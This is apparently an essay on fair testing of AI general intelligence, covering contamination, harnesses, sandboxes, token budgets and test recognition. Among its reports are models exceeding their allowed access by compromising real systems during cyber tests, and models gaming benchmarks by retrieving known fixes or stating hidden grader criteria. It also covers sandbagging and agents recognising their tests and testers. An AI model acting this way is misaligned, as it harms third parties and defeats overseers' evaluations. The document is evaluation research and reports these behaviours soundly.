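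The standard score is still useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended a uniform setup as the fair way to compare models. The foundation also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with only its own notes. An agent on a very long job has to decide what to write down before it loses the rest, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 70.3% measures how well it played under that restriction. A system that scored 100% in both setups would be somewhat more general.

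### When a harness does the work

Other harnesses add more than memory, such as one built by researchers at Duke University that lets a model write Python programs to search its past moves. In a version of one public game, this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to human design choices that suited some games and not others, since the harness builders had worked with three of the public games.

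The first result is still evidence that Opus 4.6, given the right tools and strategy, could play at least one game that it had failed completely in the standard setup. It is harder to say how much of the success was due to the model, because a person had already decided how it should approach the problem.

The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves, without exploring or learning anything. The foundation does not count results on public games as evidence of progress.

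### Other tests of self-directed experiment

AutumnBench, which Warrier and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), separates exploring from scoring. The system first explores one of 43 small grid worlds without reward, then faces a related task, such as filling in a hidden part of the picture, reaching a specified state or noticing that a rule has changed. This design avoids one problem with ARC-AGI-3, where the system loses points for finding out how the game works. Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with three leading models, and the people did better.

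*NewtonBench* (2025), by Zheng and colleagues, contains 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. The system chooses the settings of a simulated experiment, sees the measurements and has to find the law behind them. The laws are altered versions of real ones, so a formula remembered from a textbook will give the wrong answer. Giving stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them perform worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that fitted reasonably well.

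Both sets of results come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to what current models can do, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

### Training for exploration

Developers can train a model for an exploration test without seeing its games. They can have a model invent thousands of similar games, play them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. The resulting system might need little exploration in the real test because its training had already covered most of the mechanisms.

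*ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that something like this happened with the earlier versions. During a test, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt never mentioned the colours or the name of the test. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training, whether or not Google intended this.

The foundation protects the test by keeping most of the new games unpublished and making them unlike the public ones. It asks developers not to retain data from the tests, but admits that some may leak over time, because the games have to pass through the developers' systems. These measures do not prevent a developer from training on a very wide range of invented games.

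Training on similar games would not make the ability worthless, since people also bring years of play to the test, and a system that had practised on enough different games might have learned how to explore. Less similar tasks are a better check of this than more games of the same kind. In the troubleshooting test *ACED*, GPT-6 Astra fully succeeded in fewer than half of the cases. Its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore overstates how well it experiments elsewhere, though *ACED* also requires practical knowledge that the games do not.

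### Pictures for people, numbers for models

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a coloured picture. In OpenAI's tests, the models received it as text, with 4,096 values for each full grid. A person playing from the same text would probably do much worse, because they couldn't see at a glance which cells formed an object.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. The grid of numbers meets this standard because it contains everything in the picture. But they recognise that translating between two forms may take computation, so even a complete interface can require extra work from one kind of subject. They mention Scott Routley, a Canadian man whom doctors had thought to be in a vegetative state. Researchers later found from brain scans that he could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining things, so his earlier silence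 had shown only that nobody had found a suitable way to ask him.

How much the number format held models back is disputed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The foundation argues that perception was not the limit, because Opus 4.6 could reach 97.1% on a game in the same format. This is good evidence for that game but weaker evidence for the others, since the Duke harness let the model process the grids with code, which may have made them easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's later scores show that the format does not stop a sufficiently strong model, but they do not show how much it lowered weaker models' scores.

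### The game as a confined world

A designed game also isolates the system, which interacts only with a grid, through at most seven kinds of action. ARC Prize itself describes ARC-AGI-3 as having a "tightly bounded scope", with fixed rules and definite goals, and does not treat GPT-6 Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the result but expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

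This confinement is very different from a white room, because the system can run experiments and each level contains enough information to solve it. A failure is therefore much harder to excuse, as long as the harness lets the system remember what it has found. The confinement matters more when interpreting a success, because it can make experiments easier. If a key always does the same thing in the same situation, one trial can show what it does there, whereas a laboratory experimenter may need hundreds of trials to distinguish a small effect from noise.

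The designers also guarantee that every game has a solution, and people have already found it. A chemist looking for a drug does not know whether any available compound will work, and has to decide when to stop. No ARC-AGI-3 game tests that decision, because it is always worth continuing.

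## The case for withholding knowledge and help

The best argument for isolation is that, unless the tester controls what a system already knows and what it can consult, a right answer may come from reasoning, memory or somebody else's work. For example, the harness that replays human moves gets a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's public games, and a tester who saw only the score could not tell that it had learned nothing. In the earlier probability example, memorised answers made a pass on the open test weaker evidence than a pass in isolation.

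### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Language models learn from so much text that even their developers may not know whether a particular test was in it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct check on four base models, trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write text that was not in its input: the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers and the original misspelling "examble".

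The check counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. Marking every leaked question wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models. On some of the benchmarks, ERNIE's score fell to nearly zero. The other three models' averages fell by between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

| Test | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong |
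|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 |

The 3.7% in the last column is the highest score ERNIE could get when 96.3% of the programming questions count as wrong, so it does not mean that ERNIE can solve only 3.7% of programming problems. Among the questions that did not count as leaked, ERNIE got about 97% right in science and 86% in mathematics. Only new questions could show whether it can really solve such problems or had memorised other questions that the strict rule missed.

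Altering the questions is another check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original form but 68.0% after changes to the requirements or the starting code. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. But Kimi also produced details it could not have worked out. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges given. When testers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it stated all four ranges that the hidden grading program would check.

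Contamination does less damage to comparisons between models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares how 47 public models did on original and paraphrased questions. It first calibrates this method on models trained under known conditions, most of them on leaked tests. Contamination mostly raised scores without changing the ranking. However, a claim that a system can do something depends on the score itself, so a reliable ranking is little help in testing for general intelligence.

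### Answers from outside

A model that has not memorised a test's answers can still look them up during the test. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, a contaminated programming test, with SWE-bench Pro. Both tests use real software bugs that people have already fixed, so the fixes may be online or in the project's records.

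In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which makes programming software. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving one in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. According to gmagazine, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access.

The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points without them. It could apparently have worked out roughly three quarters of the fixes it had looked up. Looking up an answer is therefore not evidence that a system couldn't have derived it, and the tester needed the restricted test to find that out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes taking the same precautions, blocking network access and deleting the project history from after each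 bug report.

### Chollet's definition

The definition of intelligence in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a reason to control a system's knowledge even when the test has not leaked. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may instead owe its skill to rules that programmers wrote or to millions of practice games. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like, and the skill then shows little about how well the system generalises.

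Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes to a system's intelligence in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it has received since. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that experience.

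Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill at a card game that is equally new to both. The amounts of information below are invented.

| | Priors | Experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| System B | 50 | 150 | 200 |

System B is five times as efficient, but a tester who counted only experience would rank System A first because it needed less practice. The tester therefore has to know both quantities or hold them equal.

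A test can equalize prior knowledge without eliminating it. Chollet built the first ARC test around priors chosen to be as close as possible to those people are born with, so that people and machines could start from a similar point.

How efficiently a language model seems to learn depends on when its experience begins, which is hard to say. The model looks very inefficient if we count its training, since it has read vastly more than any person, but if we count only the test, it may learn a new game from a few examples and look very efficient. A similar problem arises with people, because evolution shaped their brains before they were born.

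The definition of general intelligence used here, unlike Chollet's, does not penalise a system for needing a lot of training. Withholding knowledge is essential for measuring how efficiently a system learns, but when measuring what it can do now, it matters mainly for making sure the tasks are unfamiliar.

### How a system came by its skill

Stuart Armstrong, whose forum post advised testers to "be unfair", argues that the same skill can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on how it was acquired. He imagines pupils who give a school inspector brilliant answers about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart. The inspector then learns that the principal expected these questions and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. They clearly have some ability, but their answers no longer show that they are well educated.

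Armstrong would take success on the Turing test much more seriously if it came unexpectedly from a program designed to track rats across a city than if it came from a program designed to pass the test. He would therefore test a chatbot on calculus, a music program on conversation and a calculus program on music.

Armstrong would also be impressed if a system designed for language could control a machine well enough to catch a ball. A commenter objected that developers could simply attach a separate ball-catching program. Armstrong replied that this was why the system's origin mattered, since only a skill that arose without such additions would be sure evidence of general intelligence. The commenter answered that people also have specialised brain systems for vision and movement, which their general reasoning could not replace. This is a fair point, because an added program stops the catch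 from being evidence of general intelligence without being evidence that the system lacks it.

One of Armstrong's suggestions was to disconnect an AI from the internet, wait for society to change, and test it on ideas that had appeared since.

### Rediscovering relativity

A tester can train a model only on texts that predate a known discovery and see whether it makes that discovery, without waiting for a new one. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has promoted the best-known version of this test. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he proposes training a system with a knowledge cut-off of 1910 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He says the answer for now is "clearly no". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he moved the cut-off to 1911, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*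 (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article.

The idea predates Hassabis's published version. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed a test in which an AI without training on human knowledge must work out from observations of the night sky that the planets circle the Sun. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) then set out a detailed procedure, using special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, as its example.

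1. A committee checks the training method and only then reveals which discovery it has chosen, so that developers can't tune the system to it.
2. The system trains on the knowledge available before the discovery.
3. It receives the questions that puzzled scientists at the time, worded so that they neither hint at the answer nor imply that one exists.
4. It can request experiments. A separate team supplies the results if people could have done the experiment then. Otherwise the system has to invent the apparatus.
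5. The test ends when the system gives an answer or decides that it can't.

The system lacks little besides later knowledge. It can act, and Benrimoh and colleagues would allow it a body or simulated senses, so the comparison with a deprivation tank hardly applies.

The cut-off date changes how much the model has to discover. By 1910 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A model with Hassabis's cut-off could read about both and would only have to complete general relativity, whereas a model trained on text up to 1900 would have to work out those earlier ideas too.

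### Hla's model

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried the harder version with a small language model called Machina Mirabilis. One version has 3.29 billion parameters, according to its description, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Large current models train on trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words, while the label of Hla's standard version indicates 22 billion. A related model with a 1905 cut-off trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers, according to *GPT-1905*.

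张 reports that Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, though, and produced plausible phrases in the style of its sources without connecting the physics.

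The one good answer is weak evidence of discovery, because a model that makes many attempts will sometimes produce a promising phrase by luck. The lift is also a large hint. Einstein used it to get from acceleration to gravity, and Benrimoh and colleagues would not allow hints. The standard version of Hla's model was also trained on some text from after 1900, which is why Hla made a stricter one.

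Keeping out knowledge from after a cutoff date is difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Despite filtering, facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War got into the model. Such facts can come from wrongly dated documents or a modern editor's introduction to an old book.

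Old text is also harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that, given the same computation, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%. Modern software reads the pages more accurately, but sometimes adds modern facts to the text.

### What a failure would show

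Nearly every physicist alive in 1910 failed to find general relativity, including many with good laboratories. Failing a test that almost all capable people would fail can't rule out general intelligence. Passing it would be very strong evidence of exceptional ability, provided none of the withheld knowledge had leaked. Benrimoh and colleagues propose their test as a sign of superintelligence and accept that a system might fail it and still develop superintelligence later.

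One reason they give is a lack of data, since an AI that failed with the texts of 1905 might succeed with today's much larger supply. Yet 22 billion tokens is a great deal by human standards, since someone who read for four hours a day for 50 years would get through only about a billion words. By Chollet's definition, needing so much more text than Einstein did would count against the system, although Einstein also learned from everything he saw and touched. By the definition used here, a lack of data is still a reasonable excuse for failure.

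Levine and colleagues show how to check that excuse. They trained a "modern twin" of their model on recent web text, using the same design and amount of computation. The old-text model did worse on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. A tester could give Hla's model an ordinary physics exam from 1900. If it failed that too, the tester could infer nothing about its ability to make great discoveries from its failure to find relativity.

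The lack of a laboratory does little to excuse a system that fails to arrive at general relativity. Einstein developed the theory without doing new experiments, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's laws. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that there was too little data to arrive at the theory by generalising from observations. He thinks language models can work out what follows from a set of assumptions but can't get from experience to new assumptions, and that they need models of the physical world to supply sensory grounding. If he is right, failing the test correctly indicates a fault in how developers built and trained the system.

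Hla's small model can't establish such a general limit, and there is some evidence against one. In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 quotes the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who called the disproof a real conceptual advance because it introduced new abstractions on a small scale. But Mullainathan also reports a failure that is hard to explain by missing information. He and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it came up with a different, wrong law for each.

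Simulated worlds make it easier to tell the explanations apart. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. The designer can make sure the available evidence is enough to find the laws and that no book contains them.

Testing a system on unsolved problems also rules out leaked answers. Claude can't have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no proof existed. The tester gets much of the benefit of withholding knowledge while letting the system keep its library and tools. However, failure shows little, since the problem may be too hard for anyone.

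### Signals without meaning

Chollet allowed a system roughly the priors people are born with. Matej Šprogar's benchmark, *AGITB*, allows no priors and tests whether untrained models can predict meaningless binary signals.

One of the twelve tests requires a model that has received no input to predict an empty signal, so a model with any built-in expectation fails. Another disrupts the input after the model has learned a pattern and checks whether the model still predicts better on average than an untrained model or chance.

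A signal can't switch on twice in a row. With $k$ signals and a pattern that repeats every $n$ steps, this leaves $L_n^k$ possible patterns, where $L_n$ is the $n$th Lucas number (each Lucas number is the sum of the previous two). Three signals and five steps give $11^3=1{,}331$ patterns, few enough to store. Ten signals and 20 steps give $15{,}127^{10}$, or more than $10^{41}$, so a model can't pass by storing them all.

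Šprogar writes that humans pass all the tests and no current AI does, but the human result is an assumption. Four of the tests compare internal states in ways that nobody can apply to people, and Šprogar accepts that an adult may appear to fail the first test because of earlier experience.

Some of the requirements in *AGITB* even exclude better learners. A model must be unable to adapt to a signal that breaks the rule against repetition, and it must eventually become unable to adapt to learnable patterns. *AGITB* controls prior knowledge very strictly, but failing it is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

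### Withholding talk of consciousness

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner's test, mentioned earlier, withholds knowledge for another purpose. In Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, the philosophers David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel explain that the AI must not learn about human consciousness or ideas derived from it, such as ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies. The argument is that if the AI can still discuss these ideas fluently, its understanding must come from its own experience.

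This is a test of consciousness, not intelligence. A system might solve every problem and still not understand the idea of reincarnation. Udell and Schwitzgebel also doubt that the test would persuade many people, because those who think consciousness needs a biological brain would dismiss a pass, and those who readily credit sophisticated machines with consciousness would not need the test to convince them. Withholding what humans have written about consciousness would also be difficult. Levine and colleagues could at least use dates to decide what to remove, but references to inner experience occur in almost any novel or letter.

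### The extended mind

All these tests assume that a tester can separate a system from its aids. Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged that assumption in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

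If Clark and Chalmers are right, taking away Otto's notebook changes who is taking the test, much as damaging Inga's memory would. An AI agent that keeps its own notes and consults them at every step resembles Otto. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a mind can depend on an object without the object becoming part of it. Whichever side is right, an agent may have different abilities with its notes than without them.

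The argument covers only some aids. Clark and Chalmers require the information to be reliably available, easy to reach and automatically trusted, and they doubt that the internet would usually qualify. A fix that an agent finds on an unfamiliar website during a test is more like advice from a stranger than like Otto's notebook.

Even an aid that qualifies as part of an agent's mind can spoil a test. If somebody had copied the exam answers into Otto's notebook, he might count as knowing them, but he would not have worked them out. Nor did ERNIE work out its memorised answers, although they were stored inside the model. A tester can therefore accept the extended mind and still withhold answers. But if Clark and Chalmers are right, a tester who removes an agent's own notes tests only part of that agent.

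## Tests of AI models in closed computer environments

Developers and government testers now run many of their AI agent tests in closed environments. The agent can usually read files, run programs and correct its mistakes, but it can't consult websites, ask outsiders for help or use software the tester has not provided.

### How testers build a closed environment

The model usually runs on its developer's servers. It sends commands to a separate, isolated machine called a sandbox, which carries them out and returns the results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that a sandbox for cybersecurity tests have no internet access by default, and no outside connection except the one to the model. Testers should check these restrictions before every evaluation. They should tell the model what it may and may not do, and monitor each run so they can stop it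 if the model breaks those rules. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish an impossible task.

The tester then has to choose the tools, limits and scoring. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices for an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The experiment ran six models on five benchmarks with the same harness.

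| Choice | What McFadyen and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Tools | A command line and Python for programming and mathematics, none for medical and general questions |
| Limit on work | Between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt |
| Memory | A summary by the model replaced older material once the record exceeded 130,000 tokens |
| Answers | Up to 999 submissions per attempt |
| Scoring | Automatic checks of programs and mathematical answers, and a second language model to grade written answers |

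Many cybersecurity tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated system. They are easy to score, because the agent either returns the right data or doesn't. But *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) says they lack realism and complexity and represent defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive software. One of these, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers score agents by how many of its 32 steps they complete.

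### Why laboratories cut off the internet

Laboratories tightened their test environments in 2026 after models acted on real systems. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet.

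In August, AISI reported an incident in its own testing. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the access was meant to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI has since tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, and it had resumed most of its tests by October.

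Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. After an incident of its own, OpenAI raised its security standards, which it says has been very costly and has delayed its research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access.

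The laboratories took these measures for safety, which does not show whether a test is fair. An examiner who keeps a learner driver off the motorway may protect other drivers, but will find out little about how the learner drives there.

How much a closed environment limits an agent depends on the task. An agent repairing a self-contained program may need nothing from outside, but one using unfamiliar software may need the manual. The tester can often put the manual in the sandbox, so the agent can read it without the risks of outside access.

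Developers build safeguards into their models to block dangerous requests. Testers who measure dangerous skills often switch these safeguards off because they would hide what the model can do. A model without safeguards needs stronger confinement, which is also likely to keep it from performing fully.

### The same model with a larger budget

Because every token costs money, testers also end a run after a fixed number of tokens, hours or dollars. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing an agent on a small budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, since the agent may fail only because the run ended too soon.

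They measured the effect by giving the same models more tokens than testers usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
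| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the usual token budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on programming tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, raising the budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect, so a lack of tokens can't explain the models' mistakes there.

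Extra working time may not explain the whole gain on the other benchmarks either. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so a larger budget also allowed more guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when it did not, which suggests that part of the larger gain came from the feedback.

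AISI measures a model's time horizon in cybersecurity as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of AISI's short security tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If a model succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, the tester can't tell whether it has reached the limit of its ability without giving it more tokens.

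A spending limit has a similar effect. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a security benchmark drawn from real software, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 11.0% to 19.2% when its limit went from $5 to $10. The limit was meant to make comparisons fair, but it penalised this model for its high price per token.

A larger budget doesn't improve results on every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares two security benchmarks. On Cybench, which tests attacks, success rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, which tests defence, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. *CT0* (2026) warns that a Cybench score reported without its budget reflects the budget as much as the model.

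Newer models generally gain more from a large budget than older ones do. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped making progress, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview completed most of the steps. A small budget makes strong and weak models look more alike. Hu and Frank found that awkward question formats had the opposite effect, usually lowering the scores of small models most. So a tester can't correct for isolation by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

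A system that needs 50 million tokens to solve a problem has still solved it. But it is slightly less general than a system that needs fewer, just as a system that needs a notebook is slightly less general than one that can work without it.

Restoring memory or access to information can raise a model's score for different reasons. Keeping its earlier reasoning removed an obstacle for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, whereas access to the project history and the internet gave Claude Opus 4.8 the chance to copy known fixes on SWE-bench Pro. The tools available to a model also change after its release, so AISI lists new tools, such as web search, among the reasons to retest it.

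### Looking for a model's upper limit

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, training or a better harness to try to bring out a model's full capability. Without it, a tester may mistake the limits of the setup for the limits of the model.

One method is to run the model with several budgets and see whether its score is still rising at the largest. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the rate of improvement as

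$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here $B$ is the largest budget and $y$ is the success rate at a given budget, in percentage points. The result is the number of points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. They treat anything below 1 as a sign that the score has levelled off. For example, a model that solves 60% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million has a rate of about 3.3, so a larger budget would probably still help.

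By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short security tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

A high score can also come from luck. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable by a model only if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing, and to predict the results of runs with larger budgets from runs with smaller ones.

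METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, says that testers can report a score alone if spending more hardly changes it, but that the measure has to take spending into account if the score rises steeply with spending. METR also favours comparisons with people, because they help testers predict how a model will do on entirely new tasks.

None of these methods can prove that a model has reached its limit. A score may level off because the harness restricts the number of turns, or because the model needs another tool or strategy. A harness can also inflate the score, for example when researchers build their own strategy for a game into it.

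Success is easier to interpret than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a model that completes a task has conclusively shown that it can, so the result is a lower bound on its capability. This is true only if the model completed the task in the way the tester intended. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of a run as well as its score.

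### Simulated networks and real ones

A closed environment can also make a model look more capable than it would be elsewhere, because a simulation leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. A recent example is Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which represents a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every completed run, both of these OpenAI models took control of the part of the network they were told to target. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

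| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. The models received a goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in earlier ranges.

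The result is strong evidence that these models can carry out a long investigation in an unfamiliar computer network. Being cut off from the internet did not prevent this, because the network itself contained plenty for them to explore and test.

The result is weaker evidence of what the models could do to a real company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main reasons:

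- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- AISI had switched off one standard protection, which did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
- The models had one narrow, clearly defined goal.

The absence of defenders and the extra access are the most serious of these limitations, because both made the task easier. A security team might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, which is appropriate for measuring capability, but the results do not show what the public versions would do.

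Other differences may have made Zero Energy harder than a real network. It had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which often help real attackers. AISI also notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. The 100% success rate therefore can't be converted into even a rough success rate against real companies.

Simulated tasks also tend to give quick, reliable feedback. An agent can test its program or solution and see at once whether it works. AISI finds that extra computation seems to help most in such cases, and suspects that it helps less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. A manager who changes a company's hiring policy may wait years for a result and still not know what caused it. A model's success in a sandbox is weak evidence that it could do such work.

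Scoring rules can widen the gap between a model's test results and its usefulness in practice. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer, instead of its best, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Someone asking for medical advice would not have a grader to pick out the best answer.

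Testers can narrow the gap by using a copy of a real system. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration errors in a staging version of AISI's own research platform, a copy for trying out changes. They found real problems and fixed them. The models' skills were evidently useful outside invented puzzles, but because staff took part in the search, the exercise does not show what the models could have found alone.

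### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognize from an artificial setting that it is being tested. A simulated company may have an invented name, no customers and files that all relate to a single problem. Removing internet access does not remove these clues, and the sandbox may contain others. In April 2026, AISI reported running an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

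This agent had worked out a good deal about its surroundings from scattered evidence, which is a sign of ability. Its case does not show how often models recognise ordinary tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The rate is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A tester who counts only explicit remarks will then underestimate the rate.

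A capability test can still work when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Many people try harder when they know they are taking an exam. If a model does the same, its score will be closer to the maximal capacity that Gignac and Szodorai want to measure, though further from its usual performance. The danger is that a model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting this.

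Whether a model recognises a test matters more when the tester wants to know how the model will behave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester will see it misbehave in only 2% of runs. These figures are invented, but the error could be just as large in practice, and repeating the test would not reduce it.

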